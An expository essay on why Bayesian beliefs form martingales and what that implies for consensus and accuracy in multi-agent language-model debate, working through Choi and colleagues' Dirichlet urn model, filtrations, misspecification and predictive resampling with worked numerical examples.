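# The Martingale Property of Bayesian Beliefs in Repeated Debate, and What It Implies for Consensus

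## Beliefs, rounds and martingales: the background

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, see each other's answers and answer again, for one or more rounds. The agents are usually copies of a large language model. An agent's "belief" in the correct answer here means only the probability it assigns to that answer. As the agents update on each other's answers, should we expect this belief to rise, fall or stay the same?

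An agent may correct a mistake after reading a peer's reasoning, or abandon a correct answer because it is outnumbered. If these happen about equally often, average accuracy stays about the same.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that, in an idealised model, an agent's belief is a martingale if it matches the average belief of the agents it listens to. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. They built the model to explain their experiments on seven sets of test questions, where a majority vote among agents that had not communicated accounted for most of the gain usually credited to debate.

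*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a contrasting theorem by Hu and colleagues, who treated debate as inference about hidden concepts and proved that it beats a majority vote under certain conditions. The two theorems rest on different models, so both can be true. Which one applies to a given debate depends on the assumptions that debate satisfies.

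### One round of debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave one of the earliest versions of the procedure. In its example, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answers 225 and the other answers 595, which is correct. Each agent then receives the other's full solution and is asked to update its response. The first now gets the rubies right but makes a mistake with the emeralds and answers 560, while the second stays at 595. After one more exchange, both answer 595.

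Choi and colleagues formalise the procedure for N agents. In round 0, every agent answers the question on its own. Language models pick their words partly at random, so even identical copies can give different answers. In round t, each agent receives the question again, together with its neighbours' answers from round t − 1, and produces a new answer. An agent's neighbours are the agents whose answers it sees, including itself. All agents answer simultaneously, so no agent sees a round-t answer before giving its own. After the last round, a vote picks the most common answer. With zero rounds of debate, the procedure is a majority vote, so voting is a natural baseline.

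*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. Agents answered simultaneously in 47.0% of the designs and took turns in 42.4%. In 72.2%, every agent could see every other agent. Among the 97 designs with an explicit rule for settling the final answer, 46.4% used a majority vote. Simultaneous answers, full visibility and a majority vote are therefore each the most common choice, but a theorem about debates with all three leaves out a large share of the field. When agents take turns, an early answer can anchor all the later ones, which can't happen within a simultaneous round.

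### Fair games and expected change

The mathematics comes from gambling. Suppose a player starts with $100 and bets on repeated tosses of a fair coin, winning $1 on heads and losing $1 on tails. If the first two tosses are heads, the player holds $102. The next toss leads to $103 or $101 with equal probability, so the average is $102. This average is a conditional expectation, the mean of an unknown quantity given what has happened so far.

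A filtration gives "what has happened so far" a precise meaning. It is the growing record of information on which the expectations depend. In the coin game, the record after two tosses contains both results, and later tosses add to it without erasing anything. For debate, Choi and colleagues define the record as the history of all the agents' beliefs, round by round, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses the same definition. The choice of record matters because it changes the expectations. For example, a player who has already seen the third toss does not expect to hold $102 after it.

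The lecture notes KTH's *Martingales* define a martingale by three conditions. The record up to step n must determine the present value Xₙ. The expected size of Xₙ must be finite, which is automatic for beliefs because they lie between 0 and 1. The third condition does the work:

E[Xₙ₊₁ | Fₙ] = Xₙ

Here Fₙ is the record up to step n, and the left-hand side is the expected next value given that record. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the condition with a share price whose expected value tomorrow, given everything known today, is today's price.

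If the coin is bent so that heads comes up 60% of the time, the player expects to gain 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.20 on each toss. This expected change, given the filtration, is called the drift. A process whose drift is never negative is a submartingale, and one whose drift is never positive is a supermartingale, such as the player's fortune when heads comes up 40% of the time. The "sub" in submartingale refers to the present value, which is at or below the expected next value. A martingale has zero drift, so it meets both definitions.

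A martingale's value can change at every step, but the expected change is zero. The player with the fair coin wins or loses money on every toss, and after 100 tosses the player's fortune is typically about $10 away from where it began. Similarly, an agent's belief in the correct answer might rise from 0.6 to 0.9 in one run of a debate and fall to 0.2 in another. A large recovery from an early mistake, like the one in the treasure-chest example, is therefore not evidence against the martingale property, and neither is a collapse. Evidence of drift has to come from averages over many runs.

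### How an answer changes a belief

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and an agent gives A a probability of 0.6 before hearing from anyone. This starting probability is called the prior. To update on a peer's answer, the agent also needs a view of how that answer depends on the truth. If it thinks the peer names the correct answer 70% of the time, whichever answer that is, then the probability of hearing "A" is 0.7 if A is correct and 0.3 if B is correct. These probabilities of the observed evidence under each possible truth are called the likelihood.

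Before the peer answers, the agent can work out how likely it is to hear "A":

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

So the agent expects "A" with probability 0.54 and "B" with probability 0.46. These are its predictive distribution, the probabilities it assigns to what it will observe next. If the peer says "A", the updated probability of A is 0.42 / 0.54, or about 0.78. If the peer says "B", it is 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39. The updated probability is called the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. These calculations use the agent's own estimate of 70%. If the peer's real record is better or worse, the predictive distribution differs from the true distribution, the probabilities with which the peer's answers actually occur.

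Choi and colleagues use a simpler update rule that doesn't require estimating agents' reliability. In their Dirichlet model, an agent's belief is a list of positive weights, one per possible answer, and each answer the agent sees adds one to the matching weight. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of proportions. If the weights are 3 for the first answer and 2 for the second, the agent's belief in the first answer is 3/5, or 0.6. One more vote for the first answer changes the weights to 4 and 2 and raises that belief to 4/6, about 0.67. A vote for the second answer instead would lower it to 3/6, or 0.5.

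The fraction 3/5 is a posterior mean, the average value of the unknown proportion under the agent's probabilities after it has updated on what it saw. The same rule applies in a round with several neighbours. If an agent with weights 3 and 2 sees five answers, including its own, and four name the first answer, its belief becomes (3 + 4) / (5 + 5) = 0.7. In general, if an agent has weight a on the correct answer and total weight S, and it sees n answers of which c are correct, its belief moves from a/S to (a + c)/(S + n).

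The total weight measures how firmly an agent holds its belief. Weights of 30 and 20 also give 0.6, but one more vote for the first answer moves that belief only to 31/51, about 0.61. Since every round adds to the total, later rounds tend to move beliefs less than early ones, which is partly why beliefs in this model eventually settle. Real agents also differ in firmness. Du and colleagues found that prompts encouraging agents to stick to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. In the Dirichlet model, a larger starting total also slows beliefs down, but it does not reproduce the improvement in answers, because slower beliefs have no more drift than faster ones where the martingale theorem applies.

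To answer a question, an agent in the model draws a set of proportions at random from its Dirichlet distribution, then draws an answer according to those proportions. Averaged over the first draw, an agent with a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer gives that answer 60% of the time. A single agent's belief in the correct answer therefore equals its accuracy, so researchers can estimate the belief by measuring the accuracy.

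The other feature of the update is that a vote for a wrong answer adds as much weight as a vote for the right one, and the reasoning behind an answer adds none. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* compares the process to Pólya's urn, a model in which someone draws a coloured ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Each neighbour's answer is one more ball, and no colour has an advantage. In the treasure-chest example, by contrast, the agents exchanged whole solutions, and the first agent used its peer's working to correct its ruby count. Whether real debates resemble the urn closely enough is an empirical question.

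### Belief, average belief, consensus and the vote

Claims about debate often conflate four quantities that can differ widely: one agent's belief in the correct answer, the group's average belief, consensus, and the accuracy of the group's voted answer. The table gives all four for three groups of five agents answering a question with two possible answers. In the first two groups, the agents draw their answers independently. In the third, all five repeat a single shared answer.

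| | Five agents with belief 0.6 | Three with belief 0.9, two with belief 0.15 | Five with belief 0.6, all repeating one shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief in the correct answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of consensus | 8.8% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Probability that the voted answer is correct | 68.3% | 79.7% | 60% |

The average belief is the same in every case, but the vote is right anywhere from 60% to nearly 80% of the time. A vote among independent agents is right more often than a typical member of the first group because the majority is still right when two of the five agents are wrong. If all five repeat one answer, the vote can no longer correct an error. Voting can also be less accurate than a single agent. If five independent agents each have a belief of 0.4, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

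"Average belief" is ambiguous when some agents hold their beliefs more firmly than others. If one agent has weights 3 and 2 and another has weights 2 and 18, their beliefs in the first answer are 0.6 and 0.1, and the plain average is 0.35. Choi and colleagues also define a collective belief, which adds up the agents' weights for an answer and divides by the total of all weights. Here that gives 5/25, or 0.2, because the firmer agent counts for more. The two averages are equal when all agents have the same total weight.

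Consensus here means that all agents give the same answer. Some work uses the term more loosely. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a software framework in which a "majority consensus" needs only 50% of the agents and a "supermajority consensus" 66%. Researchers also disagree about whether debate should aim at consensus. Motger and colleagues quote one early definition in which the agents arrive at a common final answer and another that does not require one. Consensus depends on the agents' answers, so equal beliefs do not guarantee it. The five agents in the first column have equal beliefs but all give the same answer less than one time in eleven.

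The gap between individual and voted accuracy also appears in real debates. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, through five rounds of fully connected debate. On arithmetic questions, the agents' mean accuracy in the fifth round was 49.4%, while the voted answer was right 67% of the time. On a commonsense test, the figures were 83.4% and 84.3%. A gap this small would be expected if the agents were mostly giving the same answers by then.

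The martingale theorem applies to a single agent's belief, so the accuracy of the vote can change even if each agent's belief has zero drift. If debate turned the first group in the table into the third, every agent would still be right 60% of the time, but the vote would be less accurate.

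## Whose expectation: the filtration and the predictive distribution

An expectation depends on a set of probabilities and a record of what has already happened, and people watching the same debate can differ in both. An agent may expect no change in its own belief while an onlooker with better probabilities or a fuller record correctly expects that belief to rise or fall.

### The proof from iterated expectations

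Take any unknown quantity Θ whose expected size is finite. To get a belief, let Θ equal 1 if a particular answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The mean of Θ is then the probability of that answer. If Fₙ is the agent's record after n pieces of evidence, its posterior mean is

Mₙ = E[Θ | Fₙ]

The expectation uses the agent's own probabilities for Θ and for all the evidence. By the law of iterated expectations, a better-informed estimate, averaged over the extra information, equals the less-informed estimate. Since the record Fₙ₊₁ contains everything in Fₙ,

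E[Mₙ₊₁ | Fₙ] = E[ E[Θ | Fₙ₊₁] | Fₙ ] = E[Θ | Fₙ] = Mₙ

which is the martingale condition.

When there are only finitely many possible observations, Bayes' rule gives the same result directly. Suppose the agent gives a hypothesis H the probability P(H) and is about to make an observation x. Its posterior will be P(H) × P(x | H) / P(x), and it expects to see x with probability P(x). In the average over all possible observations, the two P(x) terms cancel:

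Σ P(x) × P(H) × P(x | H) / P(x) = P(H) × Σ P(x | H) = P(H)

In the earlier example of a peer's answer, the average is 0.54 × 0.78 + 0.46 × 0.39, or about 0.6, which was the agent's prior.

The proof doesn't depend on where the evidence comes from. The source could be an expert, a liar or ten copies of the agent, and the observations can depend on each other in any way. The proof requires only that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that the average uses the agent's own predictive distribution. An agent that expected further evidence to raise its confidence, on average, would already have a reason to be more confident.

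*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) traces the classic use of this fact to a 1949 paper by Joseph Doob. He used it to show that if the data come from the agent's model, the posterior mean converges to the unknown quantity.

### One signal, several expectations

Suppose an agent gives hypotheses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and is about to receive a signal that it believes is 70% accurate. Its belief in A will become 0.7 if the signal favours A and 0.3 if it favours B. The agent considers the two signals equally likely, so its expected belief in A after the signal is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5.

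Now suppose A is true and the signal really is 70% accurate. The signal favours A with probability 0.7, and the expected belief in A is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If the signal is only 40% accurate and the agent still assumes 70%, the expected belief in A is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

The agent follows the same rule in all three calculations, and only the weights in the average differ. By symmetry, the last two figures would be the same for belief in B if B were true. The table extends the example to other accuracies and to a second signal, whose errors are independent of the first signal's.

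| Probabilities used in the average | Belief averaged | After one signal | After two signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own predictive distribution | Belief in A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True distribution, signal 70% accurate | Belief in the true hypothesis | 0.58 | 0.638 |
| True distribution, signal 60% accurate | Belief in the true hypothesis | 0.54 | 0.569 |
| True distribution, signal 50% accurate | Belief in the true hypothesis | 0.50 | 0.50 |
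| True distribution, signal 40% accurate | Belief in the true hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.431 |

The agent can work out the figure of 0.58 itself. It doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but it thinks the signal will favour the true one 70% of the time. So it expects to move towards the truth, but doesn't know whether that means towards A or away from it. Its expected belief after the signal is 0.5 in A and 0.58 in whichever hypothesis is true.

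In debate, "belief in the correct answer" means belief in whichever answer is true. The iterated-expectations proof covers an agent's belief in a fixed answer, averaged over the agent's own uncertainty about what is correct, so it does not show that belief in the correct answer has zero drift. Choi and colleagues need a separate argument for that, in which they take the expectation under the probabilities with which their modelled agents actually answer.

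In the row for a 50% accurate signal, the average belief stays at 0.5, but the belief is not a martingale under the true distribution. A martingale must have zero expected change from every point it can reach. Suppose the first signal raises the belief to 0.7. The second then moves it to 0.845 or back to 0.5 with equal probability, for an average of 0.672. From 0.3, the corresponding average is 0.328. The expected fall from 0.7 and the expected rise from 0.3 cancel in the overall average, so a flat average over many runs does not establish the martingale property.

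A higher expected belief in the truth is also not always a better belief. If the agent knew that its signal was 60% accurate, its expected belief in the truth after one signal would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Overrating the signal raises this to 0.54, but the hypotheses that the agent then considers 70% likely are true only 60% of the time.

The harm in the last row comes from misjudging the signal's accuracy. An agent that knew its signal was 40% accurate would treat it as evidence for the opposite answer, and its expected belief in the truth would again be 0.52.

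### Why a correct model favours the truth

The rise from 0.5 to 0.58 is an instance of a general result, which is easiest to prove with odds. Let H be the true hypothesis and p the agent's belief in it. The odds against H are (1 − p)/p, so a belief of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and a belief of 0.1 gives odds of 9. When the agent observes x, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by

P(x | H is false) / P(x | H is true)

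Since H is true, x occurs with probability P(x | H is true), provided the agent has that likelihood right. The expected multiplier is the sum of the ratios, each weighted by this probability. The denominators cancel, leaving the sum of P(x | H is false) over all observations, which is 1. The odds against the truth are therefore a martingale under the true distribution. In the example, they start at 1 and become 3/7 with probability 0.7 or 7/3 with probability 0.3, so their average is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.

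The belief in H is p = 1/(1 + odds), where the odds are those against H. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the expected next belief is at least 1/(1 + expected odds), which equals the present belief. Belief in the truth is therefore a submartingale, and its drift is positive unless the evidence is uninformative. If some observations are possible only when H is false, the expected multiplier is below 1, which strengthens the conclusion.

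The agent needs only a prior above zero and the right probabilities for the evidence under the hypothesis that is in fact true. It can be wrong about how the evidence would behave if H were false. The odds argument also works for one rival hypothesis at a time. *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* (2021) proves that beliefs converge in a model where players learn from the payoffs of a repeated game, using the ratio of belief in each rival to belief in the truth.

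The result has been rediscovered more than once. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) stated in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* that the expected multiplier of the odds in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. He credited Alan Turing with both this result and the theorem that the expected logarithm of the multiplier for a true hypothesis is positive.

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved the submartingale result for any sequence of signals, including dependent ones. They had asked many economists and statisticians whether they knew the result, and none did. Some committed Bayesians objected that the statement was unnatural, presumably because it averages over probabilities that the agent cannot use without knowing the truth.

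Their example shows how little a belief can move towards the truth on average. Alice thinks a die is fair with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, she thinks it is loaded so that a five comes up one time in five and each other face four times in 25. Suppose it is loaded. There is an 80% chance that the first throw is not a five, which lowers her belief that the die is loaded from 0.1 to 0.0964. A five raises it to 0.1176. Weighted by the loaded die's probabilities, the average is 0.10064, slightly above where she began.

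Francetich and Kreps also bound the probability that belief in the true hypothesis falls very low. If its prior is 0.5, their inequality implies that the belief is below 0.01 at any given time with probability at most about 15%. The odds martingale gives a tighter bound. A belief below 0.01 means the odds against the truth are more than 99, and a non-negative quantity with mean 1 exceeds 99 with probability at most 1/99, or about 1%. Both bounds assume correct likelihoods.

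Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, compared whole predictive distributions, not just their averages. In their comparison, Alice and Carroll both predict what Alice will believe after the next signal, but Carroll knows that the hypothesis is true. If Alice's current belief is p, Carroll gives each possible next belief q a probability q/p times as large as Alice does. He therefore gives more probability than she does to every value above p and less to every value below it.

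This ratio also gives the exact size of the drift. Carroll's expected value for Alice's next belief is her average of q × q/p, which works out as

p + (variance of the next belief) / p

where the variance uses Alice's own probabilities. In the 70% example, the next belief is 0.2 above or below 0.5, so its variance is 0.04 and the drift is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08. The more an agent with a correct model expects its belief to move, the larger the expected move towards the truth.

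### Questions on which a sound agent is misled

Carroll's forecast can reverse if he knows more than that the hypothesis is true. Hart and Rinott give an example with three equally likely states, in which the hypothesis is true in two of them. Alice expects her belief in it to stay at 0.667. If Carroll knows only that the hypothesis is true, he expects her belief to rise to 0.685. If he also knows which of the two states holds, he expects it to rise to 0.713 in one and fall to 0.657 in the other. In the second state, the evidence on average lowers Alice's belief in a true hypothesis, even though her likelihoods are correct.

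The same thing can happen to an agent that listens to peers. Suppose peers are 90% accurate on ordinary questions and 20% accurate on trick questions, and that two questions in seven are trick questions. Their overall accuracy is 70%, and an agent that can't tell the two kinds apart is right to rely on that figure. Starting from 0.5, its expected belief in the correct answer after hearing one peer is 0.66 on ordinary questions and 0.38 on trick ones. The average over all questions is 0.58, as the theorem requires. Listening to peers can therefore help on average while systematically doing harm on a recognisable class of questions, and a test set made up mostly of trick questions would show only the harm.

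The expected belief in a false hypothesis can rise too. With only two hypotheses it must fall, because the two beliefs add up to 1 and the expected belief in the true one rises. With three or more, the expected belief in a false hypothesis close to the truth can rise while the expected belief in one further away falls. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.2, 0.6 or 0.7, with equal prior probabilities, and the true value is 0.7. After one toss, the expected belief in 0.7 rises from 0.333 to 0.387 and the expected belief in 0.6 rises to 0.36, while the expected belief in 0.2 falls.

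In a second paper, *Posterior Probabilities*, Hart and Rinott (2022) studied long sequences of such observations. They found cases, even with independent coin tosses, in which the expected belief in a false hypothesis rises and falls many times. For a wide class of standard models, they proved that this expected belief eventually only decreases.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

So far we have assumed that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the evidence correctly. If none does, the model is misspecified. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that a Bayesian's beliefs are then still a martingale under the agent's own probabilities. But the data follow a different law, so Doob's argument no longer guarantees anything about what the agent will come to believe.

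One of their examples is a fair coin watched by an agent that considers only two possibilities, a 25% and a 75% chance of heads. Suppose its current belief in 25% is 0.75. Tails would raise this to 0.9, and heads would lower it to 0.5. The agent gives tails a probability of 0.625, so it expects

0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75

The coin is fair, so the true expectation is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. This is lower than the agent's current belief, though the agent expects no change on average.

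This agent's belief never settles, but keeps swinging between near-certainty that the coin favours tails and near-certainty that it favours heads. If the agent instead considers the values 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, its belief settles on 0.6, the closest of the four to a fair coin.

Martingale methods still have some use for wrong models despite such failures. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* ranks an agent's possible models by how accurately they predict, and uses the ranking to restore part of the standard convergence argument.

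A debating agent runs this kind of risk if it misjudges its peers, for example by treating five copies of the same model as five independent witnesses. It could not detect the mistake from its own expectations, because the iterated-expectations proof holds whether or not its model of the peers is accurate.

### What the observer already knows

An expectation also depends on the record it is conditioned on. In the earlier Dirichlet example, four matching answers out of five raised an agent's belief from 0.6 to 0.7. Someone who reads those answers before the agent does already knows that its next belief will be 0.7, so for that reader the belief is not a martingale. Choi and colleagues condition on the agents' weights but not on the answers drawn from them, so the next update remains uncertain.

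Even partial knowledge of the future can create drift. Suppose an onlooker learns in advance that the player with $100 and a fair coin will hold exactly $110 after 100 tosses. The onlooker has no reason to expect more of the $10 gain on one toss than on another, so the onlooker's expected change is $0.10 per toss. If the player holds $98 after 50 tosses, the player must gain $12 in the remaining 50, and the expected change rises to $0.24 per toss.

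In *Enlargement of Filtrations*, Grigorian and Jarrow (2023) work through the continuous version of this case. For a random path whose endpoint is known, the drift at each moment is the remaining distance divided by the remaining time. They focus on finance, where the better-informed observer may be an insider who can profit from the drift.

A martingale remains a martingale when the record gains information that has no bearing on what comes next. An onlooker who also knows the temperature in the casino has a larger record than the player, but the fortune is a martingale in both. In general, a smaller filtration is said to be immersed in a larger one if every martingale in the smaller is also a martingale in the larger. For a single fact added at the start, Grigorian and Jarrow give the exact requirement that the fact be independent, conditional on the initial record, of everything the smaller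 record will ever contain. The correct answer to the question does not meet this requirement whenever the evidence is informative. The figure of 0.58 is an example, since an onlooker who knows that A is true has the agent's probabilities and one extra fact.

A smaller record causes no such trouble. Suppose a belief Mₙ is a martingale relative to a large record Gₙ, and let Fₙ be a smaller record that still determines the belief. Iterated expectations give

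E[Mₙ₊₁ | Fₙ] = E[ E[Mₙ₊₁ | Gₙ] | Fₙ ] = E[Mₙ | Fₙ] = Mₙ

so the belief is a martingale relative to Fₙ as well. If an agent's belief has zero drift given the history of every agent's beliefs, it also has zero drift given only its own history, as long as the probabilities stay the same. The converse can fail. *Semimartingales and Shrinkage of Filtration* (2018) notes an exception for processes called local martingales, but it cannot affect beliefs, which are bounded.

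The last step of the proof fails if the smaller record does not determine the belief. A researcher who sees only an agent's answers has to estimate the agent's belief from them. The calculation then shows that the researcher's estimate, E[Mₙ | Fₙ], is a martingale.

A better-informed observer's own belief is also a martingale. *Carthaginian Enlargement of Filtrations* (2011) gives the general construction, which is the expectation of the less-informed belief's final value given the larger record. This expectation is a martingale in the larger record, and averaging it over the extra information gives back the less-informed belief. Two Bayesians who share a prior can therefore each expect no change in their own belief, while the better-informed one expects a change in the other's.

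### Starting from predictions

The proofs so far began with a prior and a likelihood. One branch of statistics starts instead from the predictive distribution and requires predictions to satisfy the martingale property.

The traditional requirement is exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence of observations does not depend on their order. A Bayesian who treats observations as independent draws from an unknown distribution has exchangeable predictions. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2004), in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables*, studied a weaker requirement, that the sequence be conditionally identically distributed. This means that, given the record at any time, all future observations have the same distribution. An agent with such predictions gives rain the same probability tomorrow as on any later day, although it may revise that probability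 every evening.

This condition is equivalent to the predictions being martingales. By iterated expectations, today's probability of rain the day after tomorrow equals the expected value of the probability that the agent will announce tomorrow evening. If it also equals today's probability of rain tomorrow, then the expected next prediction equals the present one.

Every exchangeable sequence is conditionally identically distributed, but the reverse is not true. Berti and colleagues cite Olav Kallenberg's result that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is both conditionally identically distributed and stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same when it is shifted in time.

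A modified version of Pólya's urn, one of their examples, separates the two ideas. Here the number of extra balls of the drawn colour can change from draw to draw. Start with one white and one red ball, add one ball after the first draw, and add three after the second. If the first ball is white, the urn holds two white balls and one red, so the probability of white is 2/3. The second draw changes it to 5/6 if the ball is white and 2/6 if it is red. The expected value is

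2/3 × 5/6 + 1/3 × 2/6 = 2/3

The number of added balls doesn't affect the martingale property, as long as it is fixed before the draw. If the urn holds a white balls out of S, and d balls of the drawn colour are added, the expected white share afterwards is (a + d × a/S)/(S + d), which equals a/S for every d. A number that depends on the colour drawn would break the property. With one ball of each colour, adding three balls after white but only one after red would raise the expected white share from 0.5 to 0.567.

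Fong and colleagues turned predictions of this kind into a method of inference. In their view, uncertainty about an unknown quantity comes from missing observations, because anyone who had seen the whole population could calculate the quantity. Their procedure, predictive resampling, simulates the missing observations. It draws one observation from the current predictive distribution, updates the distribution as if that observation were real, and repeats these steps many times. It then calculates the quantity from the real and simulated observations together. Repeating the whole simulation gives many values, whose distribution is the martingale posterior.

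Suppose a statistician has ten recorded answers, six of them correct, and wants to know the long-run share of correct answers. In the simplest version of the method, the statistician picks one of the ten at random, adds a copy of it to the collection, picks again from the eleven, and continues. This is Pólya's urn again, starting with six balls of one colour and four of another. The final share varies from run to run, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15, and this variation is the statistician's uncertainty about the long-run share.

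If the predictions come from an ordinary prior and likelihood, the procedure reproduces the ordinary posterior. Fong and colleagues illustrated this with ten observations from a distribution whose true mean was 2, which gave a posterior mean of 1.84. They extended the data with 1,000 simulated observations, repeated the simulation many times, and found that the distribution of the final estimates closely matched the standard posterior. The expected value of those estimates is still 1.84, because the simulated data came from the model's own predictions and could not correct its error.

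Fong and colleagues require the simulation to reflect the uncertainty already present without adding information or bias. Identical agents in the Dirichlet model do something very similar when they draw answers from their own beliefs and then count those answers as evidence.

The approach has spread quickly. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) lists extensions to quantile regression, time series and mixture models. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) uses Berti and colleagues' condition to guarantee that its posterior exists. *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables* (2026) extends the theory to sequences that meet the condition only approximately.

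### Why the property is weaker than Bayesian coherence

Fong and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up some of the coherence of ordinary Bayesian updating. The modified urn shows how beliefs can come to depend on the order of the evidence. It holds two white balls out of six after a white draw and then a red one, but four out of six after a red draw and then a white one. An agent that used the urn's white share as its belief would therefore end at 0.33 or 0.67 depending on the order, despite seeing one ball of each colour both times. Before each draw, its expected next belief would still equal its current belief.

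This agent may still be rational, because its predictions define consistent probabilities for whole sequences, in which the second observation counts for more than the first. It is inconsistent only if it also believes that order is irrelevant, as a person normally would about independent witnesses to the same fact. A Bayesian with an exchangeable model reaches the same belief in either order, but the martingale property alone does not require this.

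The martingale property also doesn't require learning. An agent that ignores all evidence and keeps its belief at 0.5 forever has a martingale belief under every set of probabilities. So does an agent that starts at 0.5 and moves its belief up or down by 0.1 on each toss of a fair coin until it reaches 0 or 1. The second agent responds only to noise, but its belief has no drift.

Every martingale between 0 and 1 is formally a rational belief about some event. The process always converges to a limit, so we can imagine tossing a coin whose probability of heads equals that limit. At every earlier stage, the process equals the probability of heads given the record so far. But the event need not be that an answer is correct. The probability that a group will eventually adopt a particular answer, given the debate so far, is also a martingale, even if that answer is wrong.

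## The debate theorem and the condition it needs

In Choi and colleagues' model, each agent draws its answer from its own beliefs, and the theorem takes its expectation over those draws. An agent's belief in the correct answer then does not change in expectation exactly when it equals the average belief in that answer among the agents whose answers it sees, including itself. This neighbour-average condition holds for identical agents that all see each other and in few other cases.

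### Agents as urns

In the Dirichlet model, an agent gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of its total weight, and each answer it sees adds one to the matching weight. The theorem concerns only the correct answer, so we can treat all the wrong answers as one. Each agent is then an urn in which white balls stand for the correct answer and black balls for the wrong ones. Kaur and Sahasrabudhe (2019) analysed networks of such urns in *Interacting Urns on a Finite Directed Graph*, six years before the debate theorem. At each step, they draw a random ball from every urn, put it back, and add new balls to the linked urns according to its colour. If every urn is also linked to itself, and each draw adds one ball of the drawn colour to each linked urn, this is the Dirichlet debate model with two answers.

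The proof relies on the total number of balls in each urn being deterministic. An agent that starts with a total weight of 5 and sees five answers per round has a total of 10 after one round and 15 after two, whatever the answers are.

### The proof

Let a be an agent's weight on the correct answer and S its total weight, so that its belief is p = a/S. It sees n answers, of which c are correct. Its next belief is

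p′ = (a + c) / (S + n)

The record F contains every agent's weights but not the answers they are about to give. Given this record, c is the only uncertain quantity on the right-hand side, so

E[p′ | F] = (a + E[c | F]) / (S + n)

A neighbour whose belief is 0.7 gives the correct answer with probability 0.7. The expected number of correct answers is therefore the sum of the neighbours' beliefs, or n × p̄, where p̄ is their average. Since a = S × p,

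E[p′ | F] = (S × p + n × p̄) / (S + n)

The proof has not yet used the neighbour-average condition. This line says that the expected next belief is a weighted average of the agent's own belief and its neighbours' average belief. The condition enters now. If p̄ = p, then

E[p′ | F] = (S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p

and the belief has zero drift.

The line before the condition also gives the drift in general:

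drift = n / (S + n) × (p̄ − p)

This drift is zero only if p̄ = p, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. When it fails, the agent's belief moves on average towards its neighbours' average, and an agent with little weight moves faster than one with more. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula in a more general model, where an answer can add any fixed amount of weight and the agent's own critique of the debate also adds weight. If the critique term is zero, increasing the weight per answer makes the drift larger but cannot reverse it.

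The proof applies equally to right and wrong answers because it never uses the fact that an answer is correct. Identical agents that see each other therefore have zero drift in their belief in every answer. In this model, the truth affects only the starting weights, and agents then repeat and count right and wrong answers by the same rule. The conclusion that debate does not raise expected correctness is therefore close to an assumption of the model, namely that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one.

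The proof holds even if agents' errors are correlated. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, say that the martingale result relies on independence, but the expected number of correct answers is the sum of the individual probabilities even when the answers are perfectly correlated. For example, if five agents with weights 3 and 2 all repeat one shared answer, which is correct with probability 0.6, each belief moves to 0.8 with probability 0.6 or to 0.3 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.6. Correlation makes beliefs vary more but doesn't change their expected value. Choi and colleagues do need independence for a different theorem, on the accuracy of a majority vote before any debate.

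The proof needs a finite list of answers and an update that counts them. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has neither, since the possible texts are unlimited and a judge gives each one a continuous score. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the model to open-ended tasks by grouping similar responses and counting partial matches. The proof would still work if every response added the same total weight, and if the expected weight it added to the correct group equalled its author's belief in that group. A judge's score isn't tied to belief in this way, so the theorem doesn't establish whether debate improves or worsens creative work.

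### Which debates satisfy the condition

A belief is a martingale over a whole debate only if the condition holds in every round, after any answers the agents might have given. Choi and colleagues prove this for three settings.

- **Identical, fully connected agents.** All agents start with the same weights, see the same answers and add the same counts, so their weights remain identical. The average of equal beliefs is the same belief.
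- **Isolated agents.** Each agent sees only its own previous answer, so its neighbours' average is its own belief. The agents can start with different weights. Choi and colleagues compare this setting to a model that repeatedly refines its own answer.
- **Isolated groups.** The agents in each group are identical and see everyone in the group but nobody outside it. Different groups can start with different weights.

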